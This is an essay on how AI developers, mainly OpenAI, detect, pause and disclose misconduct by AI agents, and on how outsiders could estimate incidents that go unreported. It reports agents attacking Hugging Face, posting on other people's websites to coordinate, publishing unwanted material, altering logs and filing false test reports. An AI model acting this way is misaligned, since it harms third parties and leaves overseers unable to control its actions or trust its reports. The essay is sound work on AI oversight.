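By November, some stops no longer required a human order. Under new OpenAI safeguards described in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. When a person orders a stop, research systems cut off the model's output within 35 seconds.

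OpenAI has also begun to change what it requires before work continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. The guidelines include investigating incidents of misalignment. Restoring or continuing a run would therefore require evidence that it is safe, and an absence of new incidents would not be enough. OpenAI treats fully rigorous documentation of this kind as a goal it has not yet reached.

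### Severity, novelty, publicity and number

| Case | Published number of acts | When the response came | What stopped | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | None; two examples | After several incidents | All internal use of the model | New safeguards and a replay of past failures |
| Hugging Face attack | One attack by hundreds of agents | At once, but days after the attack began | Risky research runs, then some training | Separate checks on each type of work |
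| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Before release | The release | Nothing; another model replaced it |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Test results, not incidents | Before release | Nothing directly; Apollo only gave advice | More training and a later version |

OpenAI stopped work involving many models after the Hugging Face attack, but stopped only one model after the long-horizon incidents. The attack's severity best explains the broader response. Severity doesn't explain why OpenAI paused that one model at all, since the known harm was an unwanted public post about a training method.

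In OpenAI's case, the novelty of the behaviour seems to have mattered more. OpenAI stresses that its existing tests had not captured these failures and that earlier models would have given up. A new kind of misconduct is evidence about the deployer's checks as well as the agent, because tests that missed it may have missed other things too. The deployer should therefore raise its estimate of unseen misconduct. By the same reasoning, the software company should react more strongly to the first altered log than to a fourth false test report.

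The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the other causes. OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down, as TechSpot pointed out. Its two-week training pause had probably started before the threat, since OpenAI's announcement described the pause in the past tense. The company had also paused the long-horizon model before telling the public about it, and had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before the newspapers found out. Fear of later publicity could still have influenced all of these decisions.

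The number of acts apparently mattered least in how developers responded. Frequency did matter for GPT-6.1 Astra and the early Opus 4, but as a rate measured over many tests. Nothing OpenAI has published indicates that it was waiting for a particular number of incidents in any of these cases.

### Incidents that developers don't disclose

These cases are a poor sample of how developers respond to misconduct, because the developers mostly chose which ones to describe. A company has little reason to publicise an incident it noticed and ignored, or a pause that turned out to be unnecessary. Someone who reads only the published accounts will conclude that developers reliably step in when agents misbehave.

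Outsiders have found incidents that OpenAI had not described. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who search the web for traces of such agents, and others found agents, apparently OpenAI's, posting messages on other people's websites to help each other with tasks. Between May and July, agents made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry site. Because these agents had permission to use the web, the researchers think they were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face.

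At that time OpenAI had given details only of the Hugging Face attack, though it had acknowledged that the same agents had also targeted other sites less seriously. If the agents on the chemistry site were OpenAI's, anyone could have seen their activity from May onwards. This somewhat supports California's claim that there were signs to notice before the attack, but it doesn't show that OpenAI saw them.

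When a developer doesn't disclose incidents, outsiders also can't estimate how many it has missed. Suppose a developer has a private list of 80 incidents, and outsiders independently find 12. If only six of the 12 are on the list, the developer seems to catch about half of all incidents, and the true total is probably near 160. If all 12 are on it, the list is probably close to complete. Outsiders could do this calculation for OpenAI only if it published its list, and the estimated total would still be too low if the same incidents are easiest for both outsiders and OpenAI to find.
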